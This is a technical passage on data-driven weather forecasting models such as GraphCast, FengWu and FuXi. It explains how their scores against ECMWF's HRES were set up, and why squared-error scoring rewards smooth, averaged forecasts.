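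The 90 percent figure comes from a scorecard that covers less than a third of the fields GraphCast forecasts. The scorecard leaves out 24 of the 37 levels, vertical wind, and precipitation. Lam and colleagues excluded precipitation, the variable many users care about most, because ERA5's rainfall has known biases.

GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3 percent of the targets for 2018, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9 percent. Lam and colleagues started two forecasts a day, about 730 in all, and calculated the difference $d$ between the two models' errors for each. They then tested whether the average difference could be due to chance:

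$$t=\frac{\bar d}{k\,s/\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences across the $n$ forecasts, and $k$ corrects for the similarity between neighbouring forecasts. Two forecasts that start 12 hours apart cover much the same weather, so they provide less evidence than two independent ones. Suppose the average difference is 2 units, with a standard deviation of 20. Without the correction, $t$ is 2.7, above the value of about 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. If $k$ is 1.5, $t$ falls to 1.8, which is not significant.

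If the two models were equally good, chance would give each about 35 significant wins in 1,380 tests, far fewer than the roughly 1,240 that GraphCast had. The percentage shows how broad GraphCast's lead was across the atmosphere, but the wins are not independent confirmations of that lead. A model that forecasts Z500 well will usually forecast geopotential at 400 and 600 hPa well too, and an advantage at day 5 tends to persist at day 5.5.

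GraphCast's losses were mostly in the stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather. When Lam and colleagues left out the 50 hPa level, GraphCast's share of significant wins rose to 96.9 percent of the remaining 1,280 targets. Leaving out 100 hPa as well raised it to 99.7 percent of 1,180. These percentages imply that GraphCast won at most one of the 100 targets at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, and a little under two-thirds of those at 100 hPa.

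There is a reason to leave out the upper levels here, although removing levels after seeing the scores can make a model look better than it is. GraphCast lost where the training weights were lowest, and Lam and colleagues had chosen those weights because the upper levels matter less for everyday forecasts. The 99.7 percent figure fairly describes GraphCast's performance in the lower atmosphere. It does not show that the model could have done equally well in the stratosphere with different weights, since giving more weight to those levels might have made the forecasts at other levels worse.

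In a count of wins, a tiny but consistent improvement also counts as much as a large one. For Z500, GraphCast's RMSE was about 7 to 14 percent lower than HRES's. Lam and colleagues scored HRES against its own analyses, so it did not start with an error as it had in the Pangu-Weather comparison. GraphCast kept most of its wins even when they blurred the HRES forecasts to lower HRES's RMSE.

In the GraphCast paper's comparison with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast was more accurate on 250 of the 252 targets for which Bi and colleagues had reported scores. The two exceptions were Z500 at 6 and 12 hours, where its error was 1.7 percent larger on average. For the surface fields, its errors were about 10 to 20 percent smaller in the first few days. Both networks started from ERA5 and forecast the same ERA5 fields, so this comparison avoids the difficulties of choosing an analysis for HRES.

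### Cyclones, atmospheric rivers and heat

Scores averaged over the whole globe are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts dangerous weather, which affects few places at a time. Lam and colleagues therefore tested GraphCast on three kinds of severe event, without training it specifically for any of them.

For tropical cyclones, Lam and colleagues compared forecast positions from 2018 to 2021 with the storm tracks in IBTrACS, the archive that Bi and colleagues had used. On the same storms and times, GraphCast's median position error was smaller than that of HRES, and the advantage was significant at lead times from 18 hours to 4.75 days. However, the HRES tracks came from ECMWF's own tracker, while the GraphCast tracks came from a version adapted to its coarser maps. Lam and colleagues did not test forecasts of storm strength, where Pangu-Weather had been weak.

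Google DeepMind (2023) also reported a live forecast when it announced the *Science* paper. In September 2023, GraphCast predicted Hurricane Lee's landfall in Nova Scotia about nine days ahead, while conventional forecasts settled on Nova Scotia about six days ahead. This shows that the model could do well without starting from ERA5, but one storm chosen after the event is much weaker evidence than the four-year comparison.

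Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that carry most of the water vapour leaving the tropics. When they meet mountains, they can bring welcome rain or severe floods. Meteorologists measure their strength by the water vapour that the wind carries through the whole column of air:

$$\text{IVT}=\frac1g\sqrt{\left(\int q\,u\,dp\right)^2+\left(\int q\,v\,dp\right)^2}$$

where $q$ is humidity, $u$ and $v$ are the west-east and south-north winds, $p$ is pressure and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. GraphCast does not forecast this quantity, so Lam and colleagues calculated it from the humidity and wind fields. Over the eastern Pacific and the coast of North America, from October to April, its RMSE was 25 percent lower than that of HRES at short lead times and 10 percent lower at long ones. Because the formula multiplies humidity by wind, a good score requires moisture and strong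 winds in the same places. That makes it a harder test than scoring the two fields separately.

The third test concerned unusual heat, which Lam and colleagues defined as a temperature in the top 2 percent for the place, month and time of day. They measured precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, and recall, the share of hot events for which there was a warning. If 20 hot events occur and a model issues 25 warnings, 15 of them correct, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. A model can raise its recall by issuing more warnings, but this usually lowers its precision.

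Lam and colleagues compared the models across this trade-off by multiplying each forecast's departure from normal by an adjustable factor. A factor above 1 produces more warnings. GraphCast had the better combinations of precision and recall at five and ten days, while HRES was better at 12 hours. The adjustment helps a forecast that identifies the right places but makes the heat too mild. The result shows that GraphCast distinguished hot events from ordinary ones better at long range, but not that its unadjusted temperatures would have produced the right warnings.

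According to Google DeepMind's announcement, GraphCast can characterise when heat will rise "above the historical top temperatures" at any given location. The test in the paper used temperatures in the top 2 percent, which occur about one day in fifty, though readers could take the announcement to mean record heat. The test does not establish how the model handles heat more extreme than anything in its training data.

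### The value of recent years

Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on data starting in 1979 and ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested them all on data from 2021. Versions trained on more recent data were more accurate, but the version ending in 2017 was still competitive with HRES without retraining.

The extra three years added only about 8 percent to the training data. Lam and colleagues suggested that recent years help the network capture current conditions, such as the phase of El Niño and the effects of climate change. Another possible explanation is that ERA5 describes recent years most accurately because it draws on more observations for them. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because each later version had more data as well as newer data. In either case, weather services have reason to retrain the model regularly.

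Google now offers a graph-network model called WeatherNext Graph, which is trained on ERA5 data and HRES starting states. It produces a ten-day forecast every six hours, starting from the HRES state.

### FengWu: an encoder for each variable

FengWu also forecasts in six-hour steps at 0.25 degrees on 37 levels. It predicts 189 fields: geopotential, humidity, temperature and two wind components on every level, plus temperature, pressure and two wind components near the surface. Unlike GraphCast, it starts from a single atmospheric state and does not forecast precipitation or vertical wind.

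Pangu-Weather and GraphCast combine all the variables at a location from the first layer onwards. For FengWu, Chen, Han and colleagues instead borrowed from networks that handle several kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Six encoders, one for each of the five upper-air variables and one for the surface fields, extract patterns separately. A transformer then combines their outputs so that the variables can influence one another, and six decoders produce the forecast. The argument for this design is that the variables have very different patterns, since humidity has sharp edges and narrow bands while geopotential is smooth.

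### A loss that learns its own weights

Chen, Han and colleagues also wanted to avoid GraphCast's hand-set weights. Trying many combinations of weights for 189 fields would be very expensive, because testing each combination means training a network. So they had FengWu produce two numbers for every field and grid point, a forecast $\mu$ and an estimate $\sigma$ of its likely error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, making the true weather $x$ as probable as possible means minimising

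$$J=\sum_{c,i}\left[\frac{(x_{c,i}-\mu_{c,i})^2}{2\sigma_{c,i}^2}+\log\sigma_{c,i}\right]$$

for field $c$ and grid point $i$, leaving out a constant. A large $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for an error, but the logarithm charges for it. Take an error of 2 units. With $\sigma=1$ the expression comes to 2.0, with $\sigma=2$ to about 1.2, and with $\sigma=4$ to about 1.5. The best choice is the one that matches the error.

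The loss thus divides the squared error by twice the square of the error's typical size. Errors that are usually 2 units get a weight of 1/8, and errors that are usually half a unit get a weight of 2. The weights change as the network improves during training. They can also differ from region to region, which GraphCast's field weights cannot. This weighting stops the fields that are hardest to predict from dominating the training, but it does not account for which fields people most need, as GraphCast's emphasis on the lower atmosphere did.

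### Training on stored forecasts

FengWu's third new feature addresses the errors that build up during a rollout. Long training rollouts like GraphCast's need a lot of memory, since a single ERA5 state on all pressure levels occupies 2.3 gigabytes. They also use each intermediate forecast only once.

Chen, Han and colleagues stored the network's forecasts in a replay buffer, a technique from reinforcement learning in which a program learns from stored records of its earlier attempts. For example, the network receives the ERA5 state for midnight on Monday and forecasts the state at 6 a.m. The program compares the forecast with ERA5, adjusts the parameters and puts the forecast in the buffer. Later in training, it uses this forecast as the input for a forecast of noon, which it also compares with ERA5 and stores. The training mixes stored forecasts with ERA5 states as inputs, and the program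 discards old forecasts when the buffer is full.

The network therefore trains on its own imperfect outputs but needs only enough memory for one pass at a time. The buffer is in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger than a graphics processor's. Forecasts can pass through the buffer many times, so the network can train on inputs from well beyond the three-day limit of GraphCast's training.

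A replay buffer takes less computation than a long training rollout, but the network doesn't directly learn to avoid producing flawed inputs. It learns to predict as well as it can from them, because the calculation traces each error back through only the latest pass. In GraphCast's training, the calculation traces an error at hour 72 back through all 12 passes, so that error can change how the network makes its first step. Some inputs in a replay buffer also come from an earlier version of the network, whose errors may differ from those of the current one.

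When Chen, Han and colleagues trained FengWu without the buffer, its errors grew much faster with lead time. The team did not run comparable tests for the separate encoders or the self-weighting loss, so how much those two features contributed is unknown.

### FengWu's lead over GraphCast

The comparison with GraphCast covered 880 targets for 2018. These were 22 of the 189 fields that FengWu predicts, each at 40 lead times, every six hours up to ten days. FengWu had both a lower RMSE and a higher ACC on 80 percent of the targets.

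FengWu's advantage was mostly at long range. The two models were about equally accurate from day 1 to day 5, except for temperature near the ground, and after that FengWu was more accurate on every variable shown. At day 10 its Z500 error was 651 m²/s² (about 66 metres in height), 11 percent lower than GraphCast's 733 m²/s² (about 75 metres). This pattern is consistent with FengWu's use of a replay buffer, which trains the network on the later stages of a forecast. Chen, Han and colleagues did not report significance tests, and the 80 percent figure counts a tiny win in the first five days the same as a much clearer one near day 10.

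They acknowledged that starting from ERA5 gives a learned model an advantage over HRES. This affects the claim about forecasts beyond ten days, because a real-time forecaster has no ERA5 state to start from. FengWu's lead over GraphCast is unaffected, since both networks started from ERA5.

Later versions addressed this. According to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), the team trained the operational FengWu further on ECMWF's analyses for 2017 to 2021, but the public version lacks this step and has only 13 levels and 69 fields. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Communications Earth & Environment* under a new title that extends the ten-day claim to operational forecasting.

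### The threshold behind "beyond 10 days"

FengWu's preprint is titled "Pushing the Skillful Global Medium-range Weather Forecast beyond 10 Days Lead". "Skillful" here means that the average ACC of the Z500 forecasts is above 0.6. FengWu's average ACC stayed above 0.6 up to 10.75 days ahead for Z500 and 11.5 days ahead for temperature near the ground.

The threshold comes from experience. ECMWF's user guide says that 0.6 has been found to mark the range up to which a forecast is useful for the largest weather patterns. No physical law singles out this value, and forecasts do not suddenly fail when they reach it. A short calculation shows roughly what it means. Suppose that the forecast anomalies are as strong on average as the real ones, with variance $s^2$, and that neither has an overall bias. The mean squared error is then

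$$\text{MSE}=2s^2(1-\text{ACC})$$

A forecast whose anomalies vary as much as the observed ones has a mean squared error (MSE) of $2(1-\mathrm{ACC})\,s^2$, where ACC is the anomaly correlation coefficient and $s^2$ is the variance of the observed anomalies. Climatology, which forecasts normal weather everywhere, has an MSE of $s^2$, so the forecast is less accurate than climatology when its ACC is below 0.5. At an ACC of 0.6, its MSE is $0.8\,s^2$ and its RMSE is only 11 percent smaller than climatology's. Multiplying every forecast anomaly by 0.6 would leave the ACC unchanged but make the RMSE 20 percent smaller than climatology's. FengWu's Z500 error of 651 at day 10 is also about 20 percent below the 816 that weekly climatology scored in WeatherBench.

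A forecast at the threshold can therefore suggest whether a region will lie under a ridge or a trough, but is a poor guide to the weather in one town on one day. The lead time at which forecasts reach the 0.6 threshold is also an average over the year, so some forecasts fall below it days earlier and others stay above it for longer.

The lead time at which the ACC reaches 0.6 is less precise than it looks. If the ACC is falling by 0.08 a day, a difference of 0.02 moves the crossing by six hours, the interval at which the FengWu team scored the forecasts. Chen, Han and colleagues warn that calculating the climatology by the hour instead of by the day can change the ACC considerably. They used daily averages for 1993 to 2016, as Lam and colleagues had. Smoothing a forecast can also raise its ACC by removing detail that would probably be in the wrong place, which is one reason ECMWF's ensemble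 mean crosses the threshold later than a single run. These effects make small differences between papers hard to interpret, though they don't cancel FengWu's advantage over GraphCast. *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reports that FengWu-GHR, a successor on a 9 km grid, extended the limit to 11 days, a gain of one six-hour step.

In June 2023 a group at Fudan University tried to avoid the trade-off between accuracy at short and long lead times that Lam and colleagues had found in training. Their model, described in *FuXi* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), used three transformers of the same design in sequence, for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. The group trained the first on single six-hour steps and then on rollouts that grew from 2 steps to 12. The second started with the first one's parameters and trained on its stored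 day-5 forecasts, and the third followed from the second in the same way. Each network continues from the last map of the one before, so neighbouring hours do not come from separate chains of forecasts as they do in Pangu-Weather. FuXi was about as accurate as GraphCast for seven days and more accurate after that. Its Z500 forecasts stayed above an ACC of 0.6 for 10.5 days, against 9.25 for HRES. For temperature near the ground, the figures were 14.5 and 10 days. FuXi's figure is three days longer than FengWu's, a gap so out of line with the Z500 results that the two teams may have calculated the climatology differently. FuXi was also the first of these models whose developers claimed to match ECMWF's ensemble mean over 15 days. On four fields it was more accurate than the ensemble mean until about day 9 and slightly less accurate afterwards, with a lower RMSE on 54 percent of the 240 combinations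 of field and lead time.

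## How the comparisons were set up and what the scores reward

Comparing a neural network with ECMWF's forecast meant choosing a starting state, a record to treat as the truth, a grid, start times and a test year. In the papers of 2022 and 2023, several of these choices gave the networks an advantage unrelated to how well they forecast. The usual score, the RMSE, also favours smooth forecasts over realistic ones, and the networks' training tended to make their forecasts smoother.

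| Comparison | Allowance for ERA5's later observations | Truth for the physical forecast | Grid for scoring | Test year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler | Network's scores shifted by six hours | As in published scores | About 1.5° | 2020 |
| FourCastNet | None | ERA5 | 0.25° | 2018 |
| Pangu-Weather | None | ERA5 | 0.25° | 2018 |
| GraphCast | Starts at 06 and 18 UTC | HRES's own starting states | 0.25° | 2018 |
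| WeatherBench 2 | None | HRES's own starting states | 1.5° | 2020 |

### Observations from after the start

ECMWF produces ERA5 by combining observations in 12-hour windows, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC. The ERA5 state for midnight therefore uses observations made up to nine hours later. Real forecasts must be issued sooner than that, so the HRES starting state uses only observations from within three hours of the start. A network that starts from ERA5 at midnight or noon benefits from six more hours of observations than HRES.

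At 06 and 18 UTC, the ERA5 windows end only three hours later, so neither model has an advantage. For this reason, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues started GraphCast at these hours, as they explain in *GraphCast* (2022), the preprint of their *Science* paper. They scored it only every 12 hours, so that the ERA5 states used for scoring also included just three hours of later observations. But ECMWF runs the 06 and 18 UTC forecasts for only 3.75 days, so from day 4 the team had to use HRES forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC. This gave HRES a slight advantage, probably less than 2 percent.

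When Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at midnight and noon instead, the extra six hours of observations reduced its errors at both short and long lead times. Rasp and colleagues put the reduction at up to 5 percent.

Keisler's six-hour shift, which counted the network's error after 78 hours as its error after 72, may have been too strict. In the 2020 WeatherBench scores, ECMWF's Z500 error grew by about 22 m²/s² every six hours between day 3 and day 5. That is 15 percent of the day-3 error and 7 percent of the day-5 error, both more than the 5 percent measured for GraphCast.

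Pangu-Weather's comparison had no such correction. Adding 5 percent to its Z500 errors would give 141 m²/s² at day 3 and 312 at day 5, still below the IFS's 153 and 334. A six-hour shift like Keisler's would give about 155 and 317, so Pangu-Weather would still lead at day 5 but not at day 3.

### Which record counts as the truth

A forecast that starts from ERA5 and is scored against ERA5 has zero error at the start. HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from a newer version of the IFS on a finer grid, so it already has some error against ERA5 at the start.

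This handicap matters most at short lead times. If the two analyses typically differ by 0.5 K, and this difference is unrelated to the forecast error, the squares of the two add. A forecast error of 0.5 K on day 1 is then measured as √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 K, 41 percent too large. An error of 2 K on day 5 is measured as 2.06 K, only 3 percent too large. Rasp and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored HRES against each analysis. For temperature near the ground, some of the difference between the two scores remained at longer lead times, probably because one analysis is consistently warmer than the other.

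FourCastNet beat the IFS at lead times of about 48 hours or less, where the IFS's handicap is largest. Pathak and colleagues treated ERA5 as the truth and computed the same scores for the IFS, apparently also against ERA5. For rain, FourCastNet had a further advantage because it had learned to reproduce ERA5's rainfall, including its errors. The wins could still be partly real, but the comparison cannot separate these explanations, because a network that forecasts the first two days well and then accumulates errors in its rollout would show the same pattern.

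Lam and colleagues removed the handicap by scoring HRES against its own later starting states. For example, they compared a 12-hour HRES forecast from 06 UTC with the state from which HRES started at 18 UTC. They did not use ECMWF's official archived analysis because it includes an additional land-surface step that is missing from the states HRES starts from. Scoring against that analysis would have again given HRES an error at the start of the forecast.

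With this method both models start with no error, but they are scored against different records. The HRES record contains detail at wavelengths shorter than 62 km, which ERA5 lacks, so HRES had a more detailed target. Lam and colleagues call this difference an important caveat, although removing the finest detail barely changed the comparison. Both records also come from the IFS. Where observations are scarce, an analysis stays close to a short IFS forecast, so a consistent IFS error can appear in both the forecast and the record used to score it.

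ERA5's windows also affect the networks' scores. When Rasp and colleagues plotted scores every six hours, the networks' errors relative to HRES zigzagged. The ERA5 states at 00 and 06 UTC belong to the same window, so a network forecasting from one to the other only has to imitate the IFS version behind ERA5. By 12 UTC the next window has begun, and the network also has to predict how new observations will change the analysis, which is harder. The GraphCast paper doesn't show the zigzag because Lam and colleagues scored only every 12 hours.

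### Grid, test year and systematic errors

Keisler scored the network on a 1 degree grid and smoothed its maps slightly to make its scores comparable with the published ones for the physical models, which used a 1.5 degree grid. Scoring on a coarse grid is standard practice, but it discards most of the detail that a model with a grid of about 10 km produces.

A finer scoring grid does not necessarily favour the finer model. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES at many resolutions. For 12-hour forecasts of temperature and west-east wind at 500 hPa, GraphCast was more accurate on the 0.25 degree grid, but HRES was more accurate when they removed the finest detail and compared the forecasts at 0.5 to 2.5 degrees. HRES probably scored worse on the fine grid because it had many small features in slightly wrong places. From two days ahead, GraphCast was more accurate at every wavelength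 for most variables, so its advantage for those variables did not depend on the choice of grid. Temperature near the ground was a notable exception.

The test year should come after the training data. Lam and colleagues trained only on earlier years and did not look at the test data until they had settled the design. Keisler set aside 2012, 2016 and 2020 for testing and trained on most other years, so the network tested on 2016 had trained on later weather. This matters less for Keisler's comparison with ECMWF because that comparison used 2020, the last year in the data.

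Lam and colleagues estimated that, because neighbouring forecasts are similar, their roughly 730 forecasts for 2018 were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the field and lead time. The smallest numbers were mostly for the stratosphere, where the weather changes slowly.

HRES was also scored without the statistical correction that weather services usually apply, as in Rasp and Thuerey's 2020 comparison. Rasp and colleagues cite studies in which such corrections improved ensemble forecasts by up to 20 percent on a probability score, depending on the variable. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's systematic errors were smaller than those of HRES for most variables up to about six days. Some of GraphCast's lead in RMSE therefore came from corrections that a weather service could also have applied to HRES.

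### What WeatherBench 2 standardised

Rasp and colleagues released WeatherBench 2 in 2023 to test all these models in the same way. The team included ECMWF researchers and several of GraphCast's developers. They made the data and code public. They started forecasts at midnight and noon every day in 2020 and converted every forecast to a 1.5 degree grid. As in the GraphCast paper, they scored the IFS against HRES's own starting states. They also used the same climatology for every model, which makes the ACC values comparable.

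WeatherBench 2 starts its forecasts at midnight and noon UTC because ECMWF's ensemble forecasts were available only for those times, although these hours favour networks that start from ERA5. To measure this advantage, it also tests versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from HRES's states. These scored much like the versions started from ERA5, although the GraphCast version had received some extra training for the purpose. ERA5's use of observations made after the forecast's start time therefore explains little of the networks' success in this benchmark.

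The benchmark also includes physical forecasts that match the networks' conditions more closely than HRES does. ECMWF had produced them by running the 2016 version of the IFS from ERA5 states on ERA5's grid. Like the networks' forecasts, they benefit from the later observations and are scored against ERA5. But they use an older model and a coarser grid than HRES, so they are easier to beat.

The standard set-up left several problems open, which Rasp and colleagues list themselves:

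- **Truth.** Because ERA5's rainfall is unreliable, they regard their rainfall scores as a placeholder until better data are available.
- **Sample size.** One year is enough for average scores but too short for rare events such as hurricanes and heat waves. The relative scores for 2018 and 2020 were similar.
- **Resolution.** The ranking of the models was much the same on different grids, but a 1.5 degree grid cannot show the value of fine local detail.
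- **Realism.** A forecast can have a low RMSE without resembling any weather that could occur.

### Why squared error favours the average

Even a perfectly fair set-up would leave the last of these problems, because it follows from the definition of the RMSE. Let $x$ be a quantity such as the temperature at one place five days from now. Given everything known at the start, $x$ can take a range of values, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any forecast $f$, writing $x-f$ as $(x-\mu)+(\mu-f)$ gives the expected squared error

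$$E[(x-f)^2]=E[(x-\mu)^2]+2(\mu-f)\,E[x-\mu]+(\mu-f)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-f)^2$$

The middle term vanishes because $x$ is $\mu$ on average. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every forecast, so the best forecast is $f=\mu$, the average of the possible outcomes. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict this average, as far as its data and design allow.

Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 hPa at one of two places, A or B, with equal probability. The table gives the squared errors, summed over both places.

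| Forecast pressure drop at A and B | If the storm is at A | If the storm is at B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 20 and 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 0 and 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If a storm is equally likely to be in either of two places, a forecast that picks one place is right half the time, but its expected squared error is no lower than that of a forecast with no storm. When the forecast picks the wrong place, the squared error counts the mistake twice, once for the storm it missed and once for the storm it put in the wrong place. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of a half-strength storm in each place has half the expected squared error, even though that outcome cannot happen. This forecast would be no use to someone who needs a warning whenever the pressure drops by more than 30 hPa, because neither of its storms is that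 deep.

The forecast of 20 and 20 also scores better on ACC, on average. If the normal drop at both places is zero, its ACC is 0.71 wherever the storm goes. The sharp guess has an ACC of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, which averages 0.5.

Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median of the possible outcomes, but this does not solve the problem. In the example, all three forecasts have the same expected absolute error. If the storm were equally likely to go to any of three places, the median at each would be zero, and the best forecast would contain no storm.

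Averaging also weakens the forecast wind. If the wind is equally likely to be 10 m/s from the west or 10 m/s from the south, the average has a component of 5 m/s from each direction, which gives a wind speed of only 7.1 m/s. Rasp and colleagues found this low bias in wind speed in both GraphCast and Keisler's network, although neither of GraphCast's wind components was biased by itself. Pangu-Weather did not have this problem.

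### The ensemble mean as a rival

ECMWF also produces a forecast that approximates the average outcome: the mean of its ensemble. In an ideal ensemble, the members and the real weather are independent draws from the same set of possible outcomes. For a single member $m$, and for the mean $\bar m$ of $M$ members, the expected squared errors are

$$E[(x-m)^2]=\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2,\qquad E[(x-\bar m)^2]=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac1M\right)$$

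A single member's mean squared error is twice the variance because both the member and the real weather vary around $\mu$. The mean of a large ensemble has half that error, so a single member's RMSE is 41 percent higher. With 50 members, the ensemble mean's squared error is 2 percent above the lowest possible value. The storm example shows the same factor of two because the sharp guess is equivalent to one member.

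HRES differed from a random ensemble member because it started from the unperturbed analysis and ran on a finer grid. At short lead times, the perturbed members spread out around a run like HRES, so it stays close to their mean. As chaos amplifies the differences, HRES becomes one possible outcome among many, and its disadvantage approaches the factor of two.

In WeatherBench 2, the ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than HRES after about two days for large-scale fields such as pressure and temperature, and after about 12 hours for wind and humidity. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi and NeuralGCM (which combines a physical solver with neural networks) had smaller errors than the ensemble mean for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble mean was the most accurate.

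A network that beats HRES at day 8 may owe its lead to smoother forecasts, since the ensemble mean also beats HRES at that range. But the networks also beat the ensemble mean in the first few days, which smoothness alone cannot explain. The comparison with the ensemble mean is imperfect, however, because the 2020 ensemble ran on an 18 km grid and did not have the later observations used in ERA5.

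### Blurring HRES

Lam and colleagues did not compare GraphCast with the ensemble mean. They thought its coarser grid made it uncertain whether it would beat a suitably smoothed HRES, so they smoothed HRES instead. They split each forecast map into waves of different lengths, using the spherical harmonics on which SFNO is based, and multiplied the waves of each length by a factor $b_l$. They chose the factors that minimised the squared error over the forecasts for 2017. The solution is

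$$b_l=\frac{\sum \hat f_{l,m}\,f_{l,m}}{\sum \hat f_{l,m}^{\,2}}$$

where $\hat f_{l,m}$ is the strength of a wave in the forecast, $f_{l,m}$ its strength in the truth, and the sums cover all forecasts and all waves of that length. If the waves are as strong in the forecast as in reality but their correlation is only 0.5, the best factor is 0.5. Waves that the forecast places at random get a factor of zero. There was a separate set of factors for each field and lead time, so the smoothing could increase as the forecast became less certain.

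Lam and colleagues applied the smoothing method to both GraphCast and HRES and compared their forecasts for 2018. GraphCast then beat HRES on 88.0 percent of the 1,380 targets, down from 90.3 percent, or about 32 fewer targets. Smoothing generally narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed which one scored better. HRES needed more smoothing than GraphCast, whose forecasts were already smooth.

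The test rules out the simplest objection, that GraphCast beat HRES only because its maps were blurrier. However, smoothing that varied by place and day could help HRES more than the test shows. The test's smoothing factors are the same everywhere on the globe and on every day, so they cannot blur an uncertain storm while leaving a well-predicted one sharp, or preserve the predictable temperature contrast along a coast. A network can do both. An ensemble mean does so automatically because its members agree on whatever is predictable, which makes it harder to beat than smoothed HRES after the first few days.

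The same method showed how much of GraphCast's smoothness came from training on long rollouts. Versions trained on fewer steps gained more from additional smoothing, and the gains generally began only beyond the lead time each version had been trained on. Training on rollouts had evidently taught the network how much to blur up to that lead time. But the versions trained on longer rollouts were still more accurate after optimal smoothing, so they had learned more than how to blur.

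### Measuring the smoothness

A power spectrum shows how much of a field's variation comes from waves of each length. Averaging over uncertain positions removes short waves first. If a wave pattern is equally likely to be 200 km too far east or west, the average of the two possibilities is the original wave multiplied by $\cos(2\pi\cdot200/L)$, where $L$ is the wavelength in kilometres. A wave 4,000 km long keeps 95 percent of its amplitude and one of 1,000 km keeps 31 percent, while one of 800 km disappears. As the uncertainty grows with lead time, longer waves fade as well.

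Rasp and colleagues found this pattern in the ensemble mean, which lost its short waves first and then longer ones. The spectrum of HRES hardly changed with lead time, as they expected of a physical model. For most fields, the networks lost much of their fine detail between 6 hours and 3 days, and most of them changed little after that. This fits with training on rollouts of one to three days, which rewards only as much blurring as those lead times require. It also helps explain why the ensemble mean, which keeps getting smoother, overtakes the networks at longer lead times.

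The effective resolution of a model is the smallest scale that it represents fully, usually the wavelength at which its spectrum begins to depart from the real one. Even in physical models, it is coarser than the grid. Bonavita's *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) estimated that Pangu-Weather's effective resolution was about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are at most 28 km apart. It became coarser with lead time, mainly during the first 24 hours. The difference from the IFS was hard to see on ordinary forecast maps. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) points out that fronts and tropical cyclones have features only 50 to 80 km across, which such models have difficulty representing. This is one reason to expect their extremes to be too weak.

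Too much fine detail can also be an error. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) compares the energy of the wind at 500 hPa in several models. At 12 hours, all of them were fairly close to ERA5. By 5 to 10 days, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had lost energy at small scales, while FuXi had too much, possibly because of noise at individual grid points. HRES and NeuralGCM remained stable. Lam and colleagues also found excess energy in GraphCast's Z500 maps at wavelengths of around 100 km, which they attributed to small artefacts that arise when the network passes data between its grid and its mesh. A realistic forecast needs a realistic spectrum, but noise of the right strength can produce the same spectrum.

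The ranking of rain forecasts can depend on the score used. Weather services often use SEEPS, which divides rainfall into dry, light and heavy and discourages forecasters from hedging by predicting drizzle everywhere. In WeatherBench 2, HRES was the best model on SEEPS, and smoother forecasts such as the ensemble mean did worse. When Rasp and colleagues scored the same forecasts by RMSE, the order reversed.

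### Changing the training goal

Defenders of learned forecasting can reply that the smoothness comes from what the developers asked the networks to minimise, and that a different training goal would remove it. The best evidence is an experiment on GraphCast itself. For waves of one length, let the real strength be 1, the forecast strength $a$, and the correlation between forecast and truth $c$. The squared error is then

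$$a^2-2ac+1=(a-1)^2+2a(1-c)$$

The first term on the right measures the error in strength, and the second the error in position. A network that cannot improve $c$ can still reduce the second term by making the waves weaker. If $c=0.5$, full-strength waves have an error of 1, while half-strength waves have an error of 0.75. To remove this incentive, a training goal has to penalise weak waves more heavily or stop the penalty for misplaced waves from shrinking as they weaken.

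*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes a modified loss based on this kind of separation by wavelength. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* reports that training with this loss improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km. The network kept its basic design, so neither graph networks nor learning from ERA5 makes blurred forecasts inevitable. The 1,250 km figure is not directly comparable with Bonavita's estimate for Pangu-Weather, because the result depends on the lead time and on how far the forecast's spectrum can depart from the real one before detail counts as lost.

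The experiment's correction of the spectrum was imperfect in longer forecasts, where the retrained network had more energy than the real atmosphere at wavelengths below about 160 km. A version trained on single steps had a larger excess, at wavelengths below about 450 km, and its longer forecasts were less accurate at all scales. Other developers have used a second network to add plausible detail to a smooth forecast, or trained a model on waves instead of grid points. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* reports that training on waves gave realistic spectra even several weeks ahead.

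Probabilistic training takes a different approach, by asking the network for a set of possible outcomes. A common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-x|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|$$

Here $x$ is the real weather, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent forecasts from the same model. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the truth, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from one another. For place A in the storm example, a model that always predicts a drop of 20 hPa has a CRPS of 20. A model that predicts 0 half the time and 40 half the time has the same first term, 20. Its forecasts differ from each other by 20 on average, and half of that is subtracted, so its CRPS is 20 − 10 = 10. The sharp forecasts score better, provided that they occur as often as the outcomes they describe. A single sharp forecast still has a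 higher RMSE than the blurred one, so a network trained on CRPS can have a higher RMSE while giving a more useful picture of the weather.

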